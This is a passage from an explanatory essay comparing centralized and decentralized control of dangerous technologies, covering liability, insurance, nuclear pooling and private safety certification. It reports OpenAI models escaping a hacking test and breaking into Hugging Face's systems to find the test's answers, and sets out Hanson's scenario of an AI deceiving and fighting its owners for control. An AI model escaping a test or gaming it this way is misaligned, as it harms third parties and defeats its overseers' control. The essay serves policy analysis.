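# Centralized and Decentralized Control of Dangerous Technologies

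## What it means to control a dangerous technology

A dangerous technology is one whose misuse or failure could harm a large part of humanity. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and engineered pathogens and the most capable AI systems are newer candidates. People who want to contain such technologies disagree about who should do it. Under centralized control, one authority decides who may hold the technology, checks the holders and stops everyone else from acquiring it. Under decentralized control, many independent actors restrain one another through prices, reputation, lawsuits, deterrence or defence. The debate between these approaches is older than any of these technologies and draws on economics and political philosophy as much as on physics or biology.

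Most products do not raise this problem. In July 2026 Panasonic recalled about 11,480 toaster ovens sold in the United States. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026), a protective sleeve did not adequately cover the power cord, which could cause a shock or a fire. Buyers had reported four tripped breakers or outlets and one oven that stopped working, but no fires or injuries. Panasonic offered a full refund. The person at risk is mainly the buyer, who chose the oven, can unplug it and knows where to complain, although a fire could spread to the flat next door.

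An engineered pathogen is different because, if someone used AI to make a contagious and lethal virus, the people who fell ill would never have dealt with its maker or agreed to any risk, and a refund would not help them. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) cites recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for layered defences before anyone turns such methods into effective weapons. *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (Pappas, August 2026) reported that the research was outpacing the rules for it.

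An externality is a cost or risk that falls on people who did not agree to bear it. Milton Friedman, an American economist and leading defender of free markets, preferred the term "neighborhood effects". In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) argued that if an incompetent doctor harms only the patient, the matter is one of voluntary contract and the state has no grounds to intervene. But if the doctor's bad treatment starts an epidemic, third parties suffer, and Friedman allowed that everyone, including the patient and the doctor, might then accept a rule that keeps incompetent people out of medicine. The same distinction separates a toaster, which mainly endangers the people who use it, from a pathogen, which can spread to others.

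### Holding, checking and stopping

The word "control" covers three functions: deciding who may hold the technology, checking that the holders are careful, and stopping people who refuse to comply. Both sides of the debate tend to conflate these functions.

The decision about who may hold a dangerous technology matters because of proliferation, the spread of the capability to more hands. With each new holder, everyone else depends on the care and goodwill of one more party. In 1945 The Nation's *Atom Bomb* predicted that every nation equipped for research and modern production would soon be able to make atomic bombs. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) explained in *The Atomic Issue* that secrecy would not prevent this, because the scientific principles had been public for decades and only a fraction of the procedure was secret. Nobody could lock the secret away or hand it to an international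 commission. Eighty years later only nine states have nuclear weapons, which suggests that something other than secrecy held most of the others back.

One authority or many separate actors can perform each function, and real arrangements combine the two. For example, no authority in the United States decides who may own a toaster oven. The maker, the shops and the buyers do much of the checking, backed by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Stopping is centralized, because federal law forbids anyone to sell a recalled product.

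Companies that make DNA to order are a closer parallel to the pathogen, because a customer could order the genes of a dangerous one. Many leading American biotech firms already apply security standards to this business, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), so private companies are deciding, order by order, who may hold such material. Senator Tom Cotton's office, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), described a bill that would require DNA makers to screen both their orders and their customers. The firms would still do the screening, but the government would gain the power to compel those that are unwilling.

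*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in the biology magazine The Scientist, argues for mandatory rules and a single federal standard because customers could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules. The same reasoning applies across national borders. An American standard is centralized for firms in America but is one of many worldwide, so whether control is centralized always depends on the territory being considered.

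In November 1945, Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, proposed centralizing all three functions worldwide under the new United Nations (Musto 2020, *Atoms for Police*). The United States would give the UN 25 atomic bombs, to be kept at five bases, and all countries would then stop producing them. A UN commission of scientists would inspect every nation, and a UN air force of volunteers would carry the bombs. The Truman administration rejected the plan, partly to keep the American monopoly. George Fielding Eliot, a retired general, worried that some 5,000 airmen would hold the power of life and death over everyone else.

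Biologists in the 1970s went nearly to the other extreme. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared the results. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes how Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues asked their field to put off certain experiments. No authority ordered the pause, but as far as anyone can tell, everybody observed it. A conference at Asilomar, California, then agreed in 1975 on guidelines that matched the level of containment to the risk of the experiment, and these became the basis for much later regulation. The episode is good evidence that a small profession can restrain itself when its members want to be careful, but much weaker evidence about people who don't want to be. The organizers also left biological warfare off the agenda.

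Some combinations between these extremes fit neither "the market" nor "world government". Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and perhaps the best-known critic of central planning, wanted one of them. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he rejected any international body that would direct how nations use their resources. Yet he also wanted a political authority above the states, very powerful within its task, that could restrain them from damaging one another. Its powers would be "mainly of a negative kind". The power to stop harmful actions would be centralized, and almost all other powers would stay where they were.

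Each of the three functions can be central or dispersed, so there are eight possible arrangements, and the usual terms "centralized" and "decentralized" describe only two of them. Sundaram similarly objects that the choice between directing science from above and leaving it alone ignores the training, professional norms and research culture that guide scientists long before regulators get involved.

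### Certification and licensing

Friedman distinguished three levels of control over occupations, which provide terms for the middle ground. Registration only puts a name on a list. Under certification, some body attests that a person or product meets a standard, but the uncertified may carry on. In most American states of his day, anybody could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants. Licensing forbids anyone to operate without official permission, on pain of a fine or jail, so a licensing authority not only checks applicants but also decides who may practise and stops the rest.

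Friedman thought certification was almost always enough and that private bodies could generally provide it. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) gives the example of barbers who can display a certificate if they have completed 53 days of training, leaving customers to choose between certified and uncertified barbers. Under licensing, by contrast, the licensed tend to end up controlling the system. Friedman cited the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of practitioners of the trade, who have an interest in keeping newcomers out. Certification limits that abuse because customers can go to uncertified barbers if certified ones charge too much.

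This remedy also makes the argument hard to apply to the pathogen. The customer of an uncertified barber knowingly risks a bad haircut, but the neighbours of an uncertified laboratory have not chosen their risk. Friedman used certification to answer paternalists, who think people too ignorant to pick their own doctor. He treated the risk of an epidemic as a separate argument for licensing, and granted that it had some appeal. He still rejected licensing for doctors because he judged that it did more harm than good in practice, but the balance could easily be different for a technology that might kill millions.

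### When each side's best move hurts both

Even actors who would all prefer restraint may fail to achieve it. An equilibrium is a situation in which no actor gains by changing only its own behaviour, but it need not be a good outcome. For example, two rival states, A and B, might each choose whether to build a new weapon. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

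| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B refrains from building the weapon, state A gets 3 by also refraining and 4 by building it and gaining the upper hand. If B builds, A gets 1 by refraining and 2 by building. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Neither can improve this outcome alone, because a state that gives up its weapon while the other keeps one drops to 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

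The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described much the same trap in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that people should give up their right to do whatever they like, provided that others do so too. But if the others will not, nobody has a reason to go first, since that would be "to expose himself to prey".

The way out is to change the payoffs. Suppose that whoever builds suffers a loss of 1.5. Against a rival who refrains, building then brings 2.5, less than the 3 from refraining. Against a rival who builds, it brings 0.5, less than the 1 from refraining. Both now refrain, so neither suffers the loss. Any loss greater than 1 has the same effect, whatever its source. A world police, an authority able to inspect anyone anywhere and to stop, by force if needed, the making or use of a banned technology, could impose it. An insurer, a boycott or a rival's threat to retaliate could also impose it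 in principle. Much of the dispute over centralized control is about which of these can impose a large enough loss reliably enough.

The arithmetic also holds only if the builder minds the loss. Some people might not, which is part of the reason for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

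### Where the debate came from

Hobbes's own answer to the trap was a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe. He argued that people are roughly equal in the danger they pose, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or with the help of others. Nobody is safe, so striking first is reasonable, and nobody builds or farms much when others may take it all. Yet Hobbes did not call for a sovereign to rule over kings. He wrote that kings face each other like gladiators with their weapons drawn, but they protect the industry of their subjects, so life under them is bearable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) identifies this as the first statement of the argument that a world state is unnecessary.

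In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe transfer their right to wage war to a federation. Rousseau found the scheme rational but doubted that anything short of a revolution could bring it about. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

A different line of thought concerns how order can arise without anyone in charge. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who know their own machines, customers and suppliers, and that much of it never fits into the statistics a planning board would receive. The price system, which nobody designed, lets these people coordinate without anyone issuing orders. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economize on tin although hardly any of them know why.

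Hayek's argument about local knowledge has limits when the good is dangerous. It gives reason to doubt that a distant inspectorate can know which technician in which laboratory cuts corners. But prices reflect what buyers and sellers care about, and may not reflect risks to strangers at all. Some of the relevant knowledge is also scientific, such as whether a virus can spread between people. Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge, as opposed to knowledge of local circumstances, a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position, though he added that someone must still choose the experts.

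Hobbes had thought that industry made a world of rival sovereigns bearable, but with the atomic bomb, a hostile sovereign could destroy that industry in a day. The philosopher Bertrand Russell therefore advocated between countries the kind of politics that Hobbes had advocated within them, as *Russell's View of Life Without World Government* observes. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb agreed. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* recounts how four scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the Manhattan Project's main sites, wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics about founding a world government and received more than 100 replies. Their colleagues there demanded international control "with teeth in it".

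In an article that TIME's *Einstein on Politics* reported with some irony, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain form a world government, commit all their military strength to it and entrust it with the secret of the bomb. Other scientists had just explained that there was no real secret, only a manufacturing process that could not stay hidden for long.

The movement was less united than its slogans suggested. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis based on the scientists' archives, finds that pacifists who wanted to abolish war competed with pragmatists who wanted only to control atomic energy. Even so, government briefly considered such ideas and produced the atomic control plans of 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the years 1944 to 1951 and concludes that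 radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens survival. The support did not last long enough to put any of these schemes into practice.

### The main positions

Market liberals hold that lawsuits, insurance and private certifiers can make most holders of a dangerous technology careful, and that licensing mainly protects those who have licences. Believers in deterrence think that rivals who can destroy one another will hold back without a higher authority. Others favour defence, and would rather spread vaccines and secure software than restrict who may hold what. Supporters of non-proliferation want to keep the dangerous capability in few hands by guarding a scarce input that every builder needs, such as enriched uranium. Some still defend Hayek's position, which is a central authority that can forbid harm to others and do little else. Advocates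 of a world police believe it is necessary once a single holder can cause a catastrophe, while their opponents fear that nobody could restrain it.

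## How liability and insurance restrain danger, and where they run out

The case for leaving dangerous technologies to the market begins with the British economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people who can bargain easily need no regulator to settle their conflicts, as long as the law is clear about who has which rights. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample $200 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops every year, and a fence would cost $100 a year. The rancher will build the fence if the law makes him pay for the damage, and the farmer will pay for it if the law doesn't, because the fence costs less than the lost crops. The fence gets built either way, and the law only determines who pays for it.

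Coase knew that bargaining is often expensive, and it is hopeless when a technology endangers everyone. A laboratory that wanted the consent of eight billion people would spend $8 billion at a dollar per agreement, before compensating anyone for the risk. Each person could also hold out for more if the laboratory needed everyone's consent. If the public instead had to pay the laboratory to stop, each person would be better off letting others pay. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments on AI policy by a legal research group, recommends letting AI developers, users and the firms between them divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract with anyone involved.

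Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became such a third party in July 2026. OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find the test's answers. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

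### A price on harm to strangers

When strangers cannot bargain over a risk beforehand, a court can make whoever causes the harm pay afterwards. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of a leak that would do $50 million of damage to its neighbours, an expected harm of $500,000 a year. A better valve that costs $200,000 a year would halve the chance of a leak and so reduce the expected harm by $250,000. Without liability, the owner saves money by leaving the valve out, but an owner who has to pay for leaks would save an average of $50,000 a year by installing it. A liable owner would also do better to close the plant if it earned less than the expected harm that remained.

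*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives a general model of how liability affects care. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident does. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a firm must pay h whenever it causes an accident, so it faces exactly this sum and self-interest leads it to take the best level of care. Under the negligence rule, which covers familiar activities such as driving, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

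Most firms would rather pay a steady premium than risk a ruinous judgment, and this gives their insurers a reason to care about safety. An insurer that covers a thousand such plants expects ten leaks and $500 million in claims a year, so it must charge each owner at least $500,000. It can charge an owner who has installed the better valve about half as much. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurers also make safety standards a condition of cover, audit their clients, and refuse to pay those who broke the terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in the argument, but some of the historical examples are persuasive. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged brick building because a company that insures a whole street gains when a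 brick house protects its neighbours, while the homeowner gets nothing for that protection. Later insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. After the law made American employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed.

A refusal to insure can stop a business. Nearly all major oil ports admit only tankers with liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to make private insurers refuse coverage to tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted, as CSIS recounts.

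### When the damage exceeds what the firm owns

All of this assumes the injurer can pay. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion is considering a project that would earn it $1 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage.

| | For society | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | 1% of $10 billion = $0.1 billion |
| Balance | −$9 billion | +$0.9 billion |

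The firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is a hundredth of the expected harm, and it goes ahead with a project that leaves society $9 billion worse off. Shavell called such a firm "judgment proof". In his own example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the notation above, a firm whose assets y are smaller than the harm h will minimize x + p(x)y, so the size of the harm doesn't affect its decision.

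The firm will also run the project too carelessly. A precaution that halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 billion but save the firm only $50 million, so the firm won't spend more than that on it. A safeguard that limited the disaster to $100 billion would be worth nothing to the firm, because a disaster of that size would still bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the same point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* about an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would exhaust the company's assets and any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point.

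Shavell showed that the negligence rule reduces the problem. Suppose the precaution costs $80 million and the courts regard it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the firm would refuse, because it would spend $80 million to save $50 million. Under negligence, it would agree, because the precaution frees it from all liability and saves it $100 million. But a careful firm then pays nothing for the remaining risk, which still amounts to $5 billion in expected harm, so it has even less reason to abandon the project. The rule also requires a court to know what reasonable care is. For AI, Weil expects victims to have great difficulty proving that a developer was careless, and current American law does not treat simply not building the system as a reasonable precaution.

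Some injurers escape liability because nobody can identify them. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from the defendant who cannot pay. The two problems need different remedies. If courts catch one culprit in ten, they can restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by ten, but only if the culprit can pay. Harm may be hard to trace for both technologies at issue here. It may be impossible to tell which laboratory a virus came from, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its own model was responsible.

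In the worst case, a catastrophe would leave no court to sue in. The threat of damages also does little to deter someone who wants to cause the catastrophe. Shavell suggested criminal penalties, notably prison, for people undeterred by the prospect of losing their assets. The threat of prison helps deter a reckless manager, but hardly deters an attacker who expects to die.

### Charging for near misses

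Since nobody can collect damages after an extinction, two proposals would collect them earlier, from smaller accidents of the same kind. The economist Robin Hanson made one of them in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many, but argues that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, in which, for example, the system tries to hide its plans and fails. He would hold developers strictly liable for the harm and set damages at

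D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, and a fight with the owner for control. Hanson left M and F open. With M at $1 million and F at 2, an accident that did $9 million of harm would cost the developer $10 million if it involved none of the signs, $80 million with three of them, and $2.56 billion with all eight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in the foom scenario, thought that the scheme could help if it were enforced worldwide. That is a large condition for a proposal meant to rely on courts and insurers.

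In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Courts would award them when an AI system causes a harm small enough to pay for, through a failure that could also have caused one too large to pay for. The amount would depend on the expected harm of the disaster that did not happen.

This scheme depends on warnings being fairly common, as the example of the firm in the table shows. The expected harm from its disaster is $10 billion. If the project also has a 50% chance of producing a smaller accident first, the punitive damages for that accident should be $20 billion, which would make the firm's expected payment $10 billion. The firm owns only $10 billion, so its expected payment is actually $5 billion, but that is still far more than the $1 billion gain, and it drops the project. If the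 chance of a smaller accident is only 5%, the damages should be $200 billion. The firm can still pay only $10 billion, so its expected payment is $0.5 billion and it goes ahead.

Weil concedes this, and also that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how much the precautions against the small accident would also reduce the large risk. This is sensible, but a court would have to estimate that effect, and AI researchers themselves disagree about it.

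The law would also have to change. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil thinks they could extend it to some AI systems. But punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred, so Weil expects that legislatures would have to act. They could also announce the rule in advance, whereas a court must wait for a case.

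### Compulsory insurance, and who would sell it

Hanson and Weil would both require developers to carry insurance, because firms that cannot pay in full have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on liability they would never have had to pay. If the firm in the table had to insure against the full $1 trillion, it would face a fair premium of $10 billion and give up the project. With $100 billion of cover, the premium would be $1 billion, exactly cancelling the firm's gain from the project.

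How carefully an insured firm behaves depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 in assets who might cause a much larger loss. Without insurance, cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to this person. With $500,000 of cover, the same precaution lowers a fair premium by $500, so insurance gives the person more reason to take care. But if the insurer cannot observe the precaution, the premium stays the same, and the person has less reason to take care than without insurance. In that case, it may be better to require a minimum level of assets.

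Insurers have a mixed record of assessing risk. Trout notes that in the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Cyber insurers did worse. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS summarizes, found that they competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed the ransomware business by reimbursing ransoms. Trout replies that cyber insurers have since begun to scan their clients' systems continuously and to require controls such as multi-factor authentication. Insurers could also test AI models fairly cheaply, but only if developers give them access. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in a June 2026 analysis that restricted releases left insurers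 to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

A LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability*, from June 2023, considers what would happen if the most ambitious AI laboratories had to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. The author worries most about a laboratory that is overconfident about safety but would still respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. Even assuming an international agreement, the author gives a 55% chance to a leaky ban, in which startups design around the definition of risky research, and only 10% to the hoped-for result of a short delay and more safety work. The author also expects some countries to tolerate insurers that could never pay. The author guesses that the requirement has only a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit and would be a little harder to implement well than a direct pause or ban, but still favours it because humanity's position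 looks precarious. These are one person's intuitions, but companies could evade any insurance mandate in this way if nobody inspected their work.

Insurers have been withdrawing coverage for AI risks. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS collected the details in a report sponsored by a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose coverage because of an accusation alone. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. An October 2025 analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with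 eight lines of corporate insurance. Coverage was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. Companies could still generally insure against bodily injury and property damage from defective AI, privacy breaches, and discrimination by hiring tools.

Much of the remaining cover is accidental. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reported in July 2026 that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Some in the industry called such warnings overblown and a way to sell new products. Those products exist, but the cover they offer is small. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million, while Munich Re pays out if a model performs worse than agreed.

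OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. If insurers will not cover a large copyright dispute, they are far from covering a catastrophe. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen separately, but a flaw in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as one did for cyber risk. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly considers cover in the billions achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but concludes that catastrophic risks will need their own instruments.

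### The nuclear pool

Nuclear power faced the same refusal in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the act pays victims in layers. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay equal shares of up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. That brings the total to about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise it to $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest. In return, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

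The arrangement has worked for accidents of moderate size, and no accident has yet drawn on the shared layer. The largest case is still the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

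The 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan, would have exceeded the American liability cap. Damages to the public passed $90 billion, whereas the Congressional Research Service puts the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. Equal shares also weaken each operator's incentive to be careful, since a careless operator pays no more per reactor into the shared layer than a careful one, though they give every operator a reason to watch the others. The United States has never relied on Price-Anderson alone to keep reactors safe, because operators also need a federal licence.

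Several proposals would adapt this model to AI. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme that would make AI firms share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, so that each has a stake in its rivals' safety. CSIS notes that the July 2026 industry report suggested about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, for which investors put up the money in advance and collect regular payments unless a defined disaster occurs. This ensures that money is available to pay claims, up to the size of the bond, but someone must define the disaster. The locations of reactors and the meaning of a meltdown are well known, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" at all.

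Even an industry fund of $30 billion would cover only 3% of a $1 trillion loss. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover the rest and charge developers in advance through compulsory fees that rise with the risk each one creates. A government can absorb far larger losses than an insurer, and the fees would give developers a reason to be careful before anything went wrong. But Trout acknowledges that even a government could not be made to pay for a catastrophe that threatened human survival.

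## Private certification in place of government standards

A safety standard, unlike a lawsuit, applies before an accident and sets out the precautions a firm should take. Private bodies write most of these standards in the United States. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) cites a government count of about 32,000 private standards in 1983. Most dealt with matters such as the size of screw threads, but at least a thousand mattered to the wider public, mainly for health and safety. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the testing company that fire insurers helped to found, had more than 500 published safety standards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had adopted about a dozen since 1973, and courts had struck down several of those.

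### The libertarian case

Friedman preferred certification to licensing for occupations. Law & Liberty's *Certification Instead of Regulation* applies the same reasoning to consumer products. It argues that brand names, sellers' reputations and testers such as Consumer Reports already protect buyers. If those protections are not enough, the government could keep its present standards but make them optional. A product that did not meet them would carry a prominent "Not Regulated" mark, an idea from Charles Murray's book *What It Means to Be a Libertarian*.

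Optional standards would also give the agency that writes them a reason not to make them too strict. An agency whose rules bind everyone has little to lose by doing so. Under Murray's scheme, firms would abandon a rule that cost more than it was worth and accept the mark instead. If their products then caused no trouble, shoppers would learn to ignore the mark, much as Californians ignore the cancer warnings that state law requires of many businesses. To stay relevant, the agency would have to set standards close to what consumers wanted, though this works only for risks that consumers care about.

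Yesim Yilmaz's *Private Regulation*, published in April 1998 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, made a more ambitious proposal. It urged the federal government to consider giving independent bodies roles such as certification, inspection, monitoring and product testing. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Think Tank Wins Acclaim for "Sheer Wackiness"* collected hostile replies within hours. Michael Lemov, a former general counsel of the National Commission on Product Safety, said that without government oversight, private standards often sink to the lowest common denominator, because the producer least interested in safety can hold the others back. Reece Rushing of OMB Watch, which monitored federal regulation, disputed Cato's claim that regulation cost $710 billion a year. A federal estimate had put the cost at $279 billion and the benefits at $298 billion.

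*Regulating Regulators* (Baetjer, 2015) compares how government agencies and private certifiers are held to account. A government agency is a legal monopoly, so a drug company that finds the Food and Drug Administration too slow cannot ask another body to approve its drug. If the agency performs badly, only the political process can correct it, and Baetjer uses schools to show how weak that process is. Principals answer to a school board, the board to a state department, the department to the legislature, and the legislature to voters. Most voters have no children at school and know that one vote is very unlikely to matter, so they have little reason to find out who is failing. A private certifier that is careless or needlessly expensive can lose its customers to a better one.

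Some of Baetjer's evidence is strong. He cites a review by the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok, which concluded that the FDA had delayed useful drugs and on balance increased illness and death. His banking example is less convincing. Before the financial crisis of 2008, regulators let banks hold less capital against mortgage securities that one of the three big credit rating agencies had rated highly. American banks invested three times as heavily in top-rated private securities as other investors did, and the housing bust hit them especially hard. Baetjer blames a regulatory monopoly that no bank could leave. But the mistaken ratings came from private firms, and the government's error was to make a whole industry depend on them.

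A certifier may lose the firms that pay its fees if it is strict, or the buyers who trust its seal if it is lax. Baetjer's argument holds only if certifiers fear losing buyers more than they fear losing firms, as they have in some industries.

### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse

UL began testing products for fire safety after city governments had failed to control fire risk through regulation. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed more than 17,000 buildings and killed 250 people, and other American cities had fires on a similar scale. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton 2014) describes how developers and ordinary citizens resisted rules that would have made building more expensive, while officials lacked the money and expertise to assess so many different buildings. In 1895 an engineer named William Henry Merrill got money from fire insurers to test building materials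 and electrical devices. He and a small staff completed 75 tests that year on a budget of $3,000. By 1922, 500 million products carried the UL label.

Merrill worked hard to make the label trustworthy. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and it forbade its staff to accept gifts. In larger regions it moved inspectors between routes to keep them from growing careless. Councils of outsiders with no commercial interest in a product had to approve its test results. From 1916 UL no longer took money from the insurers and relied on manufacturers' fees.

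Manufacturers could in principle ignore UL, but other businesses made that difficult. Fire insurers covered buildings only if the builders used approved materials. Retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. Gas utilities generally refused to install or service an appliance without a certificate from the American Gas Association's laboratories, UL's counterpart for gas. Many towns went further and put UL standards into their building codes. Cheit repeats a trade saying that nobody could market an electric appliance in the United States without a UL listing, and he calls many "voluntary" standards coercive.

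The insurers and retailers exerted the kind of commercial pressure libertarians have in mind. A manufacturer who disliked J. C. Penney's terms could sell to another shop. A building code is different, because nobody in the town may build without complying. When a town adopts a UL standard, it becomes something close to licensing, with rules written by a private body. UL's record is therefore good evidence that private engineers can write and enforce sensible standards, but weaker evidence that they can do so without help from the law.

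Manufacturers also had few alternatives. In the 1980s Cheit found almost no competition between laboratories with different requirements, so a stove maker who disagreed with UL's standard had little choice but to comply. This is a problem for Baetjer, who objects to government agencies because nobody can leave them. By the time Lytton wrote, however, rivals had taken some of UL's market. UL still needed the support of most manufacturers, and its engineers talked about what they could "get away with".

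Private standards can also shut out competitors, which was Friedman's complaint about licensing boards. A maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. The US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company in 1988.

### Public and private standards for the same hazards

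Cheit compared the two systems using four hazards for which both a government agency and a private body had written a standard. He interviewed 72 people and judged whether each standard had more than trivial benefits and costs reasonably proportionate to them. Accident data were poor, so he tried only to separate clearly bad standards from defensible ones.

The private standards came from UL, the gas association and the NFPA, whose members include engineers, firefighters, manufacturers and insurers. The public ones came from the CPSC, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

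| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
| Gas space heaters | Gas association: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |
| Woodstoves | UL: reasonable | CPSC: too strict |
| Fires in aircraft cabins | NFPA: too strict | FAA: too strict |

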